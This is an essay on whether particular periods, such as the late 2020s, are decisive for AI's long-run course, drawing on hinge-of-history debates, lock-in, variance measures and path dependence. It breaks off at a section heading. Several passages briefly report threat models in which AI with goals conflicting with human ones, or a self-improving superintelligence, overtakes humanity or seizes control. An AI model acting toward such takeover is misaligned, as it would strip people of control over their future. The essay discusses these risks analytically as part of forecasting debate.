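# Are particular periods decisive for the long-run course of AI development?

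## What it means to call a period decisive

A period is decisive for a long-run outcome if events within it settle an unusually large share of the uncertainty about that outcome, and if people can affect the result. Many writers on artificial intelligence (AI) make this claim about the next few years, usually up to about 2030. They expect those years to settle, for decades or longer, questions about AI that are still open. Claims that a period is decisive are older than AI and cover very different time scales.

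The philosopher Derek Parfit made the best-known claim that a particular period is decisive. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he called the next few centuries the most important in human history, and in 2011 he wrote that "we live during the hinge of history". He thought that if humanity acts wisely during those centuries, it will get through its most dangerous time and could then spread through the galaxy. The philosopher Toby Ord and Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, have since endorsed the claim, according to the EA Forum's reference entry *Hinge of history*.

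*Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a guide that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours updated in October 2026, argues that the money, chips and researchers behind AI progress cannot keep growing at present rates much beyond 2030. Either AI soon starts to sustain its own progress or progress slows, and the guide puts this "moment of truth" around 2028–2032. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley argues, without giving dates, that governments can still restrain AI development but may at some point lose that ability.

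A much older example comes from the Qin statesman Li Si, who told his ruler in the third century BCE that the chance to unify China was "the one moment in ten thousand ages". The philosopher William MacAskill quotes him in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020) as a case of bias, because people see the importance of what is happening around them far more easily than the importance of other events. But Li Si is an awkward example of bias, because the Qin did unify China in 221 BCE, and some form of imperial government lasted there, with breaks, until 1912. His moment may well have been decisive for how China was governed, though it did very little to settle who would govern it, since the Qin dynasty fell within about fifteen years.

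A claim about AI has to name its outcome in the same way. Four things come up again and again as what the present period is forming:

- infrastructure: data centres, the chips inside them and the power plants that supply them;
- practitioners: the people who build, study and govern AI, and the habits they pick up while learning to do it;
- rules: laws, technical standards and the commitments companies make;
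- power: which companies, states or people (or, on some accounts, which AI systems) end up in control.

Someone could be right about one of these and wrong about the rest.

### Some terms from AI

Developers make a modern AI model by training a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. In the first stage, pretraining, the network works through trillions of pieces of data, predicting missing pieces of text, and small adjustments to the weights make its predictions more accurate. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, often ones with checkable answers such as maths problems, and the developers adjust it towards whatever succeeded. An agent is a model with memory and tools that works through a long chain of steps towards a goal.

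Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that does almost all cognitive tasks at least as well as people, though sources differ on the exact bar, and 80,000 Hours requires the system to do them better than people. An intelligence explosion is the sharp acceleration in progress that might follow if AI systems took over enough of AI research.

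Running a finished model, which is called inference, takes far less computing power than training one. According to Barnett, a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train, but a single cluster of a few chips can run it. The weights are also easy to copy, since those of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A government therefore has some hope of detecting the training of a dangerous model, but would find it much harder to track the model once it exists. Several arguments about timing depend on this difference.

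### How much a period settles

The closest existing definition comes from writing on lock-in. On his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky used the term in a strong sense, to mean that key facts about society, such as who is in power, stay in place indefinitely, plausibly for billions of years. MacAskill explains the problems with such definitions in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Defining lock-in as a state that nobody *can* leave excludes a regime whose rulers could change course but never do, while defining it as any state that lasts may exclude a society caught in an endless cycle of boom and bust. Such definitions can also miss events that have lasting effects even though society keeps changing. For example, if either the United States or China emerged from the race for superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) as the dominant power, its system of government might change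 a great deal afterwards, but which country had won could still matter for the very long run.

MacAskill therefore adopts a definition from *AGI and Lock-in*, a report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of the world locks in at a given time if there is notable uncertainty about its long-run form before that time and much less after it, with far fewer possibilities keeping a non-trivial probability. The definition doesn't require anything to stop changing. "Notable" and "much less" are matters of degree, and as MacAskill notes, no bright line separates lock-in in this sense from strong path dependence, in which later outcomes depend on earlier events even after the conditions behind those events have gone.

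Matters of degree call for a number, and variance is a convenient one. The variance of an uncertain outcome is its average squared distance from its expected value, so it is large when very different results are all likely and zero when only one is left. Write V₀ for the variance of the long-run outcome at the start of a period, V₁ for the variance at the end, and E[V₁] for the value of V₁ that one should expect at the start. Then

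share settled = (V₀ − E[V₁]) / V₀

Suppose an outcome is the sum of two independent parts, with variances 4 and 1, so its total variance is 5. Events in the first period reveal the first part, which leaves a variance of 1, and events in the second period reveal the other, which leaves 0. The first period therefore settles (5 − 1)/5, or 80%, of the initial variance.

The second period settles 100% of the variance that remains when it starts. The last period before an outcome becomes certain always scores 100% on this measure, however little was left to settle. Anyone comparing periods therefore has to divide by the same starting variance throughout, which here gives 80% for the first period and 20% for the second. The comparison also has to account for length. If the first period lasts 5 years and the second 50, the first settles 16% of the original uncertainty a year and the second 0.4%.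 An "unusually large share" ought to mean a difference in yearly rates like this one.

The measure also works for yes-or-no questions. Suppose people think an outcome is 50% likely today and in five years will think it either 95% or 5% likely. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p is p(1 − p), so it falls from 0.25 to 0.0475. The five years therefore settle 81% of the variance, although both answers remain possible.

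The formula uses the *expected* variance at the end of the period because the actual variance can rise. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a trade war over chips, and a trade war would bring a 50% chance of an outcome 10 points worse than normal. The variance at the start is 4.75. It rises to 25 if the trade war breaks out and falls to 0 if it doesn't. The expected variance at the end is a tenth of 25, or 2.5, so the period settles about 47% of the uncertainty, even though there is a 10% chance that uncertainty rises.

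That the expected variance never rises is a theorem, the law of total variance. It splits the variance at the start into two pieces:

V₀ = E[V₁] + Var(M₁)

Here M₁ is the best estimate of the outcome that one will hold at the end of the period. Its own variance cannot be negative, so E[V₁] cannot exceed V₀. The split also gives another way to read the measure. The share settled equals Var(M₁)/V₀, which says how far a forecaster should expect her own best estimate to move. Someone who calls the late 2020s decisive, and is also sure what she will believe about AI's long-run course in 2030, is contradicting herself. (All this assumes a forecaster with consistent probabilities. Real ones often end a period less certain than they began it, usually because they were too confident at the start.)

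In Forethought's essay, MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third by the end of this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. The figure is a judgement with no calculation shown, but it is a useful reference point. Spread evenly, the fall would be a little over 3% of the starting variance per decade. MacAskill expects it to be uneven, because he thinks AGI could quite suddenly move the world from an open future to one whose course seems clear. Anyone who calls the late 2020s decisive for the future as a whole has to expect a fall at least that uneven, concentrated in those years.

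### Who can affect it, and who can know

A large fall in variance is not enough to make a period decisive. Suppose an asteroid that nobody can deflect is heading for Earth. The month in which astronomers work out its path settles almost everything about humanity's future, but no decision made in that month matters to the long run. In the hinge of history chapter, MacAskill says more generally that a high extinction risk that nobody could reduce would be of historical interest but would give no guidance on what to do.

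The asteroid example also shows that variance can fall either because events decide an outcome or because people learn about an outcome they could never affect. Claims about the next few years tend to mix the two. When 80,000 Hours argues that the years around 2030 will show whether AI can sustain its own progress, it is partly describing a discovery. Whether more compute and current methods suffice for AGI is largely a fact about computation, which researchers will learn much as the astronomers learned the asteroid's path. People decide, however, how fast money is invested, who owns the resulting systems and what the law requires of them. The late 2020s could resolve much of the factual uncertainty while leaving most of these decisions open, in which case it would be fair to call the period "crucial" but not "decisive".

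It also matters whether people know they have an opportunity to act. MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who had an opportunity to shape the entire future of the human race but was in no position to know it. He calls such a time pivotal. The month of the asteroid would not qualify, because it offered no such opportunity. The word is also useful in a wider sense, for any time when much is settled, even if nobody then alive could do anything about it. The month of the asteroid was pivotal in that sense.

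He uses a separate measure, *influentialness*, for the times that matter to action. It is the expected good done by a unit of resources spent directly at a given time. He adapts it from a model by Philip Trammell in which the good done at a time depends on how much one spends, how quickly the returns to extra spending diminish, and a scale factor for the opportunities available then. Influentialness is the scale factor. Strictly, it depends on the person as well as the time, since a farmer in the Central African Republic may have no access to the opportunities that make the same year influential for somebody else. Investing the money and passing it on does not count as direct spending. If it did, earlier generations would nearly always be more influential, because they could let the money grow and hand a larger sum to whoever could use it best.

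MacAskill adds the example of someone who, in 1910, knew what Hitler would go on to do and could have discouraged him from entering politics, but chose not to. This person was highly influential despite changing nothing, because MacAskill measures influence by what someone *could* do. For the same reason, a decade in which governments could shape AI but did nothing would count as decisive.

The philosopher Andreas Mogensen argues in *The hinge of history hypothesis* (2022) that the definition is less clear than it looks. He asks whose probabilities go into "expected good". MacAskill says they are our own, but by our probabilities some actions open to the hunter-gatherer had enormous expected value, despite his ignorance. Bad moral beliefs raise a similar puzzle. MacAskill counts them as a main reason why people in 1600 had less influence than people today, yet they do not reduce the good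 that someone *could* have done, only the chance that he would have picked the right option.

Mogensen sketches a fix. We work out what a person would have chosen if he had tried to do the most good, given his own factual and moral beliefs, and then use our beliefs to judge how good that choice would have been. The hunter-gatherer then scores low, as he should, because he would have spent his effort on something else. This also seems the right way to judge past periods in AI, by asking what a well-meaning engineer or official of the time would have done, given what people then believed.

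Mogensen also objects to how MacAskill distinguishes investment from direct spending. MacAskill counts time spent on increasing the number of impartial altruists as investment, but seems to count lasting changes in a society's values as direct spending, and Mogensen cannot find a principle that explains the difference. Training the first generation of AI practitioners is a borderline case, because it could count as direct spending now or as investment in people who will act later. How influential the 2020s are could depend a good deal on how such training is classified.

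Mogensen also doubts that MacAskill is testing Parfit's idea. Parfit's hinge is a time when humanity's survival is uncertain. In MacAskill's version, living at the hinge means being among the most influential people in a civilisation that will go on to settle the stars, so anyone who knew they lived at the hinge would know that humanity survives.

Three tests come out of these cases, and it helps to give them short names.

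- **Settlement:** how much of the uncertainty about the named outcome does the period settle, compared with other periods of similar length?
- **Leverage:** can people alive at the time affect how it comes out?
- **Direction:** can they know which way to push?

An unavoidable asteroid would settle the long-run future, but it fails the leverage test because no one could change the outcome. The hunter-gatherer's time passes both the settlement and leverage tests, so it was decisive. It fails the direction test because people living then could not have known which actions would make the long-run future better, and so could not deliberately use their influence to improve it.

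It is easy to underrate the importance of knowing which way to push. If a push the right way gains as much as a push the wrong way loses, a person with a 50% chance of being right has an expected effect of zero, however much influence she has. At 60% she gets a fifth of the full gain, and at 80% three fifths. Direction also matters to the objection that the effects of what anyone does today will eventually fade, leaving the outcome as it would have been anyway. MacAskill accepts in his essay for Forethought that, to answer this objection, an effect must not only be lasting and avoidable but also change the *predictable* value of the future. People would also need to know when to act, and Barnett doubts that anyone will be able to tell when the point of no return arrives.

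### Significance, persistence and contingency

The tests apply to periods. *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) gives a more exact way to assess a single event within a period, such as the passing of a law or the building of a data centre. It considers an event that brings about some feature of the world, or makes it last longer, and splits the event's value into three factors. *Persistence* is how long the feature lasts, given the event. *Contingency* is the fraction of that time due to the event, so it is 1 if the feature would never have existed otherwise and 0 if it would have existed for all of that time anyway. *Significance* is the average value the feature adds per unit of the time due to the event.

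In symbols, let T be the feature's duration given the event, ΔT the extra duration the event causes, and ΔV the extra value. Then significance is ΔV/ΔT, persistence is T and contingency is ΔT/T. Multiply them and everything cancels except ΔV, the value the event added. Their own example has four periods:

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the feature when present | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
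| Present without the event | no | yes | yes | no |
| Present with the event | yes | yes | yes | yes |

With the event, the feature lasts four periods, so persistence is 4. Two of those periods, 1 and 4, are due to the event, so contingency is 1/2. They have values of 1 and 8, which average 9/2. The product is 9/2 × 4 × 1/2 = 9, which equals the total value of the two periods.

In easy cases like this one, the framework only gives the same answer as simple addition. It is more useful when nobody can do the addition, because rough guesses at each factor may still show that one event matters a thousand times more than another. Jakob (2022), in *Visualizations of the significance*, illustrates the factors with everyday examples from Oslo. Flu vaccines for everyone and snow sculptures in the parks both matter for one winter, but the vaccines probably have greater significance, meaning that they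 matter more while they last. Stone sculptures might be less pretty than snow ones but would have greater persistence, because they would last longer. For contingency, he imagines two equally good reforms, one due to happen at the next step anyway and the other a step after that. Someone who could bring only one forward to today should choose the later one, because that gains two steps instead of one.

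Under uncertainty, multiplying average persistence by average contingency can give the wrong answer, because the two may be inversely related. Suppose a new AI law is equally likely to be one of two kinds. The first is a law that every country would soon have passed anyway, which lasts 100 years, 10 of them because of its sponsors. The second is a law that only its sponsors wanted, which lasts 10 years, 9 of them because of its sponsors. On average the sponsors add 9.5 years. Multiplying the average persistence (55 years) by the average contingency (one half) gives 27.5 years, nearly three times too much. MacAskill and colleagues warn against this step, and define contingency under uncertainty as the expected extra duration divided by the expected duration. Here that is about 0.17, which gives the correct 9.5 years when multiplied by 55. The mistake is easy to make with AI, where the laws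 and technical designs most likely to last may be the ones that many people were about to arrive at anyway.

### Urgent, fast-changing and important

Writers often use "decisive" where one of these other words would be accurate.

A decision can be urgent without having a lasting effect. Oslo has to buy its flu vaccines before the winter or not at all, but by summer their effect has mostly gone.

The invention of calculus was important but perhaps not very contingent. Newton and Leibniz developed it independently within about a decade of each other, so if either had never worked on it, mathematicians would probably have had calculus at nearly the same date. A period can be full of events like this, which have huge consequences but depend little on anyone's decisions.

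In discussions of AI, people most often confuse decisiveness with speed. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but certain to end with the ball in one slot. He is replying to people who infer from the constant upheavals of the past that nothing will ever settle. The comparison also counts against inferring from rapid change that things are settling now, since the wheel moves fastest long before the ball drops. 80,000 Hours reports that the length of the coding, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that AI models can complete has been doubling every four months since 2024, compared with every seven months before. This is good evidence that AI is advancing quickly, but showing that these years are decisive for infrastructure, practitioners, rules or power requires a further argument that whatever people choose now will be much harder to change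 afterwards.

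## How likely any given period is to be the decisive one

In his chapter on the hinge of history, MacAskill describes two views of history that would make the present the most important time so far. He then argues that people alive today are unlikely to be in such a special position.

According to the Time of Perils view, whose name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, humanity is in a period of unusually high extinction risk. Nuclear weapons gave people the power to destroy themselves, and engineered viruses may soon do the same. On this view, within a few centuries people will either have learned to control these dangers or have spread to other planets, where one disaster can't reach everyone. Toby Ord defends the view in *The Precipice* (2020). He puts the risk of an existential catastrophe this century (extinction, or a permanent loss of humanity's potential) at about one in six, and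 attributes almost two thirds of that risk to AI whose goals conflict with human ones.

This view requires that risk is high today, that the danger is temporary, and that people can reduce it. If the risk will be higher in 2300, then 2300 may matter more. If the risk stays high forever, there is much less of a future to protect. At a constant 10% per century, humanity could expect to last only about ten more centuries.

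On the Value Lock-In view, someone will soon invent a technology that lets the people then alive fix their values for the rest of history. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writers best known for this view, think this technology will be superintelligent AI. An AI that could improve itself might overtake humanity within days or weeks, and the future would then follow either its goals or those of whoever controlled it. In his earlier forum post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), MacAskill credits Carl Shulman with a more general version, in which the crucial technology is anything that lets one generation engineer the values of the next. It could be AI, genetic engineering or advanced brainwashing.

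MacAskill tests the hypothesis that "we are among the very most influential people ever", out of an astronomical number who will ever live. He suggests reading "very most influential" as the top million, ranked by the expected good they could do by spending a unit of resources directly.

### The base-rate argument

To estimate how likely this is before looking at any evidence, MacAskill applies the *self-sampling assumption*, a principle from Bostrom's work that a person should reason as if she were a random draw from everyone who ever lives. If m people out of n have some property, her prior probability of having it is m/n. For example, a random Scot's prior chance of being among the hundred funniest people in Scotland is 100 in 5.4 million. If humanity settles even a small part of the galaxy, there could be a trillion trillion people to come, and the prior chance of being among the million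 most influential is one in a million trillion. With only a hundred trillion people to come, it is one in 100 million.

Evidence can overcome a low prior, and the Bayes factor measures how strong it has to be. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false, and

odds after the evidence = Bayes factor × odds before it

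Raising a probability from one in 100 million to one in ten changes the odds from 1:99,999,999 to 1:9. That takes a Bayes factor of about 11 million, which MacAskill rounds to 10 million. By comparison, a factor of 100 is conventionally called "decisive", and a randomised trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.05) has a Bayes factor of around 3, on reasonable assumptions. The case for either view of history rests on informal arguments about the future, and MacAskill can't see why those should count for much more than one good trial.

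MacAskill also thinks the conclusion is "fishy", by which he means something different from improbable. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 10⁶⁸, yet people who see one are right to believe it. If the cards come out in perfect order, however, they should suspect that nobody shuffled the pack. Similarly, when someone concludes that she lives at the hinge of history, another possible explanation is that she has reasoned badly. People who want the world to take extinction more seriously, among whom MacAskill counts himself, have a motive to reason badly in this direction.

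The 2019 post quantifies this. Suppose that people at the true hinge would certainly have strong-looking evidence for it, and that people in one of every hundred other centuries would have equally strong-looking evidence. The Bayes factor is then 100, which raises a prior of 1 in 100,000 only to about 1 in 1,000. The rate of false alarms limits how much the evidence can raise the probability, however good it looks to the people who have it. But this limit applies when the evidence is only that the case seems convincing. People in the Reformation had reasons to think their time was momentous, but they didn't have machines that write software. How much the existence of these machines raises the probability depends on how often a century that isn't the hinge would have them too.

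### Objections to the prior

Mogensen's complaint that MacAskill's hypothesis takes humanity's survival for granted also affects the prior. Suppose believers in a time of perils claim only that the future population is vast *in expectation*. Let N be the number of people, in millions, who are alive now or still to come. The self-sampling prior is then E[1/N], the average of 1/N across the possible futures. This can be far larger than 1/E[N], because short futures contribute most to E[1/N] while long futures contribute most to E[N]. If there is a 10% chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last, E[1/N] is at least 0.1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000, which is thirteen orders of magnitude above one in a million trillion. Vasco Grilo, commenting on the forum version of Mogensen's reply, used the same correction to estimate a prior below 0.987% for this being the most important century.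 MacAskill's formulation would put it below 10⁻¹⁸.

This helps less than it seems to, because nearly all the added probability comes from futures in which humanity soon dies out, and being among the most influential of the last few billion people is a weak sense of being at the hinge of history. MacAskill made this explicit in a March 2020 edit to the 2019 post, restating his prior as 1/n for any one century if civilisation lasts n centuries. Both views of history give a good chance that this century is the hinge and is also followed by an enormous future, but the prior for that combination is still tiny.

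Ord replied in the comments that such a prior implies too much. Suppose there is a 50% chance of extinction this century, that people could reduce it, and that survival would lead to a very long future. If humanity survives, this century will have been among the most influential ever, so the probability of both a long future and such an influential century is about one half. Anyone who puts that probability at one in a million trillion must therefore be almost certain, before examining any evidence about bombs or viruses, that no such danger exists. Ord finds this fishy too, and it does seem odd to draw such a strong conclusion about bombs from a count of people. This looks like a better objection than Mogensen's, because it applies even to MacAskill's restated prior.

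Ord's own proposal treats the hinge as an event that can happen only once, such as extinction or lock-in. It assumes that the event has the same unknown chance of happening in every period. If every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely at first, then after n periods without the event, Laplace's rule of succession gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) for the next one. Ord prefers the *Jeffreys prior*, which puts more weight on values near 0 and near 1 and gives 1/(2n + 2). *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for the coming century is about 1 in 2,000 by Laplace's rule and 1 in 4,000 by Jeffreys. Ord then measures history in human lives instead of years. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so the next century counts as roughly a twentieth of human history, and the two figures rise to 5% and 2.5%. Raising these to 10% takes a Bayes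 factor between 2 and 5.

MacAskill raised several objections, using Laplace's version for simplicity:

- The first person ever to live would be 50% confident of being the strongest person ever, even if she knew that billions would probably follow.
- The probabilities don't add up. With three people in all, the chances of being the most influential come to 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 = 3/4, although one of the three has to be.
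- The answer depends on when the count starts, which could be the industrial revolution, the first humans or the first mammals.
- The method would have predicted that the hinge was already in the past.

Ord answered that he wouldn't use the prior for strength, but would use it where one occurrence rules out later ones or where nobody knows how many people there will be. The start date also matters less if one counts lives, since early populations were small. He agreed that the last objection reflects poorly on the prior, since Laplace's rule, counted in centuries, gave only a 1 in 2,001 chance that the event would not have happened by now.

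A run of uneventful periods matters a good deal to anyone who is unsure which prior to use. Suppose someone starts evenly split between MacAskill's uniform prior and Laplace's rule counted in lives. Twenty uneventful periods have a probability of 1/21 under Laplace's rule and nearly 1 under the uniform prior, so her confidence in Laplace's rule falls from 1/2 to 1/22. Her probability for the event in the next period is then roughly 1/22 × 1/22, or 0.2%. MacAskill's own credence in 2019 that this is the most influential time was between 0.1% and 1%, although he called the range "very made-up".

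Another commenter illustrated the difference with people named Steve. The first year with a Steve in it probably comes early in the history of the name, but there is no reason to expect the year with the *most* Steves to come early. Ord treats the hinge like the first year with a Steve, while MacAskill treats it like the year with the most. Ord's model seems better for lock-in, because a real lock-in leaves later generations little to decide. But the model only gives the probability that lock-in happens. That probability bears on settlement, not leverage, because the people alive at the time may be unable to steer the event.

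### The inductive argument

MacAskill's second argument, which doesn't depend on a prior, is that the people to whom we could pass our resources will probably be more influential than we are. He argues that comparable people have become more influential over time, mainly because they have gained knowledge and opportunities, and that both will keep growing.

MacAskill compares the present with 1600, 1920 and 1970. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that mice came from piles of straw. He knew nothing of most threats to humanity's survival, could not have averted them if he had, and thought slavery natural. It would have been better for him to pass his money on to us. The case for passing money on is less clear for 1920 and 1970, since people then could have foreseen some dangers from new technology. But scientists developed the idea of nuclear winter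 only in the 1980s, and population ethics, the study of how to value lives that may or may not come to exist, became a serious field only after Parfit's 1984 book. MacAskill doubts that, without this field, anyone would reliably have put preventing extinction ahead of other causes. He thinks people today have similarly large gaps in their knowledge, for instance about how AI will develop or how well civilisation could recover from a disaster.

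Shulman disputes the first premise, at least for the twentieth century. In the comments on the 2019 post, he points out that Alan Turing, John von Neumann and others discussed advanced AI and global disaster when the field of AI was new, and that biological weapons were already a grave worry. Someone trying to reduce these risks in 1960 would have been one of very few people doing so, and founding a field does much more good per person than making an established one 1% bigger. MacAskill had written that even a few decades ago an altruist would not have thought of the risks from AI or synthetic biology, but he replied to Shulman that this was "at least too strong, and probably just wrong". If Shulman is right, influence over AI may have been falling for some time as more people have started working on the problem.

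The argument also depends on moral progress. If values change without improving, then a Victorian had no reason, by his own values, to hand his money to people who would spend it on things he thought wicked. MacAskill accepts this, and relies on later generations understanding better what is good. Ben Snodin, in *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?*, is sympathetic to the idea that moral change is only a matter of fashion, and that recent societies look better to us because they think more like us.

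Mogensen asks how later people could be more influential at all, given that earlier people shape everything later people can do. They can be only if the definition counts whatever earlier people achieve *through* later ones as investment and so leaves it out. But a person deciding whether to spend or invest has to compare the returns to each at the same date. If both returns have risen together since 1600, the rise gives her no reason to wait. Mogensen also uses the self-sampling assumption to argue against the first premise. MacAskill needs people today to be more influential than everyone before them. At least 100 billion people have lived, so the prior chance that we are among the million most influential of them is at most 1 in 100,000.

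### One planet, fast growth and a shorter horizon

MacAskill accepts that some unusual features of the present should make people more inclined to believe the hinge hypothesis. Everyone lives on one planet, so a single disaster could kill everyone. A given sum of money is a much larger share of total wealth than it would be in a civilisation spread across the galaxy, and a message can reach almost anybody at once.

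A second planet would help people survive a collision with a large asteroid, but the chance of one is only about one in 100 million a year. It would help less against a hostile superintelligence, which could probably take over two planets if it could take over one. People may also stay on Earth for thousands of years, and even after they settle the solar system they will be close together, since light crosses the width of the asteroid belt in about an hour. Living on one planet is therefore a reason to think many millennia are special, but gives little reason to single out this century.

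MacAskill thinks economic growth is the strongest evidence for the hypothesis. The world economy grows by around 3.5% a year. Even at 2% a year, after 10,000 years it would be 10¹⁹ times its present size for every atom in the galaxy, so growth at this pace has to be temporary. If particular technologies will settle the future, a civilisation that is inventing things quickly is more likely to discover one of them in any given decade. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of very fast growth should think there is at least a 10% chance that it falls within the 10,000 years around now. Splitting that 10% evenly over a hundred centuries still leaves only 0.1% for each. Fast change also makes long-term projects harder to plan, which reduces what a far-sighted person can do with her money.

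The prior changes most when the comparison covers less time. Nobody can be confident of passing resources on to people a million years from now, so MacAskill also considers a restricted hypothesis, that we are among the most influential people of the next thousand years. He still finds this unlikely, because the arguments from growth and from the single planet apply to 2200 about as well as to today. But Snodin notes that the prior against this hypothesis is much weaker. If there is one 20-year stretch in the next thousand years when altruists should spend their money, the prior chance that we are in it is 1 in 50, which is a reason for scepticism but one that ordinary evidence could overcome.

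### Five-year windows in AI

Most claims about AI compare a period of a few years with other years nearby. Suppose that exactly one of the fifteen five-year windows between 2025 and 2100 is decisive. The prior probability for any one window is then 1 in 15, or odds of 1 to 14. A Bayes factor of 14 raises the probability to one half, and a factor of 3, like that of the randomised trial, raises it to 18%.

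False alarms still reduce how confident people should be that their own window is decisive. Suppose people in two of the other fourteen windows would find the case for their own window just as convincing. Three groups would then believe they live in the decisive window, and only one would be right, so each should give its belief a probability of one third.

The number 14 is small because the supposition already limits the decisive window to a short period. The table shows how the number changes when the window could fall anywhere in a longer period.

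| Period containing the one decisive window | Number of windows | Bayes factor needed to reach one half |
|---|---|---|
| 2025–2100 | 15 | 14 |
| The next 1,000 years | 200 | 199 |
| The next 10,000 years | 2,000 | 1,999 |
| The next billion years, while Earth stays habitable | 200 million | about 200 million |

Each row is calculated on the assumption that the decisive window lies somewhere in its period, and this assumption sets the reference class. Someone who uses the first row has to argue for that assumption, and can't then count the same evidence twice. If rapid progress in AI is her reason for looking only at this century, it can't also be her whole reason for choosing 2025–2030 within it. She needs evidence that separates that window from the other fourteen. Any doubt about the assumption also lowers the prior. If she is only 50% sure that the decisive window comes before 2100, the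 prior is 1 in 30 and she needs a Bayes factor of 29.

Splitting the probability evenly between windows is also a choice. Shulman's point about pre-emption favours the early windows, because an early lock-in leaves nothing for later periods to lock in. If each window has a 10% chance of bringing the decisive event, provided it hasn't already happened, the first window gets 10% and the fifteenth about 2%. But someone who expects AGI in the 2060s should give more weight to the windows around then.

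The calculation fails if several windows share the importance, because their probabilities of being decisive then no longer add up to one. If three of the fifteen are decisive, the prior for each is 1 in 5 and a Bayes factor of 4 is enough to reach even odds, but learning that this window is decisive means less, because two others are as well. If each window settles an equal share of the uncertainty, about 6.7%, none is decisive. One window could still be the most important, settling 8% while the others settle about 6.6% each, but so small a difference would not justify reorganising a government around it.

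For AI, it therefore seems better to estimate how much of the uncertainty each period settles than to ask which period is most influential. The amount settled could well differ between data centres and laws. MacAskill still has a reason to ask which period is most influential, because if a later one will be more so, an altruist can save her money for it, however important the present is.

### MacAskill's later estimate

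In his August 2025 Forethought essay, MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Does that estimate contradict the chapter?

The chapter compares how influential people are today with how influential everyone later will be, while the estimate is about how much gets settled. The estimate therefore doesn't strictly resolve the chapter's question. If this century settles a third of the variance, two thirds remain, and the twenty-fourth century could settle half of the original variance. People then might also know much better how to use their resources.

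But the estimate fits badly with the base-rate argument. If a million centuries lie ahead and each is equally likely to be decisive, the expected share for any one of them is a millionth, and a third is more than 300,000 times that. In the chapter, MacAskill called it "an astonishing claim" that almost everything important for the fate of the universe happens within a century or less, and that this period is essentially now. A third is less than almost everything, but proportionally it is much closer to that than to an even share.

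In the essay he reasons from how AI might change the world rather than from the number of people who will ever live. He cites forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus that put the chance of AGI arriving at 77% by 2045 and 90% by 2100. He thinks advanced AI would then be more likely than not to bring explosive technological progress. That would probably concentrate power, and it would give those who held it new ways to keep it.

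MacAskill explained his change of mind in a 2025 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, which described him as "wrong(ish)" in the heading for that section. He contrasts two ways of forecasting. The *outside view* relies on broad trends and base rates, and he had used it to argue against the idea that we live at the hinge of history. The *inside view* relies on understanding how something works, as when people in early 2020 saw that coronavirus cases were growing exponentially and concluded that life was about to change. He had informally compared the two since writing his original argument, and found that a certain group of inside-view forecasters kept being right about the pandemic and its vaccines, solar power, and the progress of AI.

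He also thinks the evidence about AI has improved, because models now do well on tests of machine-learning research, the skill they would need to speed up their own development. He singles out the next five or ten years because investment in AI is going from a tiny share of the economy to a large one. That can happen only once, so he expects unusually rapid progress towards AGI in these years.

This is a real change, though the support for it is uneven. MacAskill says he wishes he had run the comparison more formally, and he says that superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, do not share many of his present views. The successful forecasts he lists came true within a few years. They are good evidence that some people can foresee fast technological change, but much weaker evidence that the same people can tell which decade will matter most in the very long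 run.

He didn't return to the inductive argument in that answer. An intelligence explosion might even strengthen it, since people living afterward would know far more than anyone does today. But they would be more influential than we are only if they still had something important to decide.

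## Why some early choices last and others fade

Whether later generations will have anything important left to decide depends on how long the results of earlier decisions last. Some last centuries longer than the reasons for them. The rails are 4 feet 8½ inches apart on more than half of the world's railway routes because the engineer George Stephenson had worked with that width, or gauge, on old coal tramways near Newcastle. He used it again for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and became the model for many early railways in Europe and North America. According to the economic historian Douglas Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, most engineers have favoured a broader gauge. Stephenson's rivals for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches, and if they had won, much of the world might now use a different gauge.

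### What keeps an early choice in place

Sunk costs are the simplest cause of path dependence. A railway that has already paid for its track will keep using it, even if better track exists, as long as running the old track costs less than building and running the new. But sunk costs protect a choice only until the equipment wears out, and no track or rolling stock from Stephenson's time is still in use.

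His gauge outlived the equipment because wheels have to fit the track and railways almost never replace both at once, so they replace each worn-out part with one of the same width. Spain still has its own gauge. This has become more of a nuisance as its economy has merged with the rest of Europe's, but the estimated $5 billion cost of converting has deterred the country.

Increasing returns explain why the gauge spread. A choice has increasing returns if it becomes more attractive as more people make it. One cause is a *network effect*, in which users benefit when others make the same choice, as a railway does when its trains can run onto its neighbours' lines. Another is *learning by doing*, in which makers improve a product and cut its cost as they gain experience. A technology with an early lead may therefore improve faster than its rivals.

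People also defend arrangements that benefit them, and the law may help them do so. In the mid-nineteenth century, British coal mines owned the wagons that carried their coal. This suited both the mines and the railways, and regulators gave the wagon owners rights that protected them from the railways. By the early twentieth century the wagons were small, antiquated and split among many owners. Puffert cites an estimate that modern wagons owned by the railways would have cut operating costs by about 56%. But a railway had to carry the old wagons at set rates or pay their owners heavy compensation, and it would have saved little until most of them were gone. After the Second World War the government nationalised both the railways and the mines, which ended the division of rights that had kept the old wagons in use, and they soon disappeared.

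### Arthur's model of competing technologies

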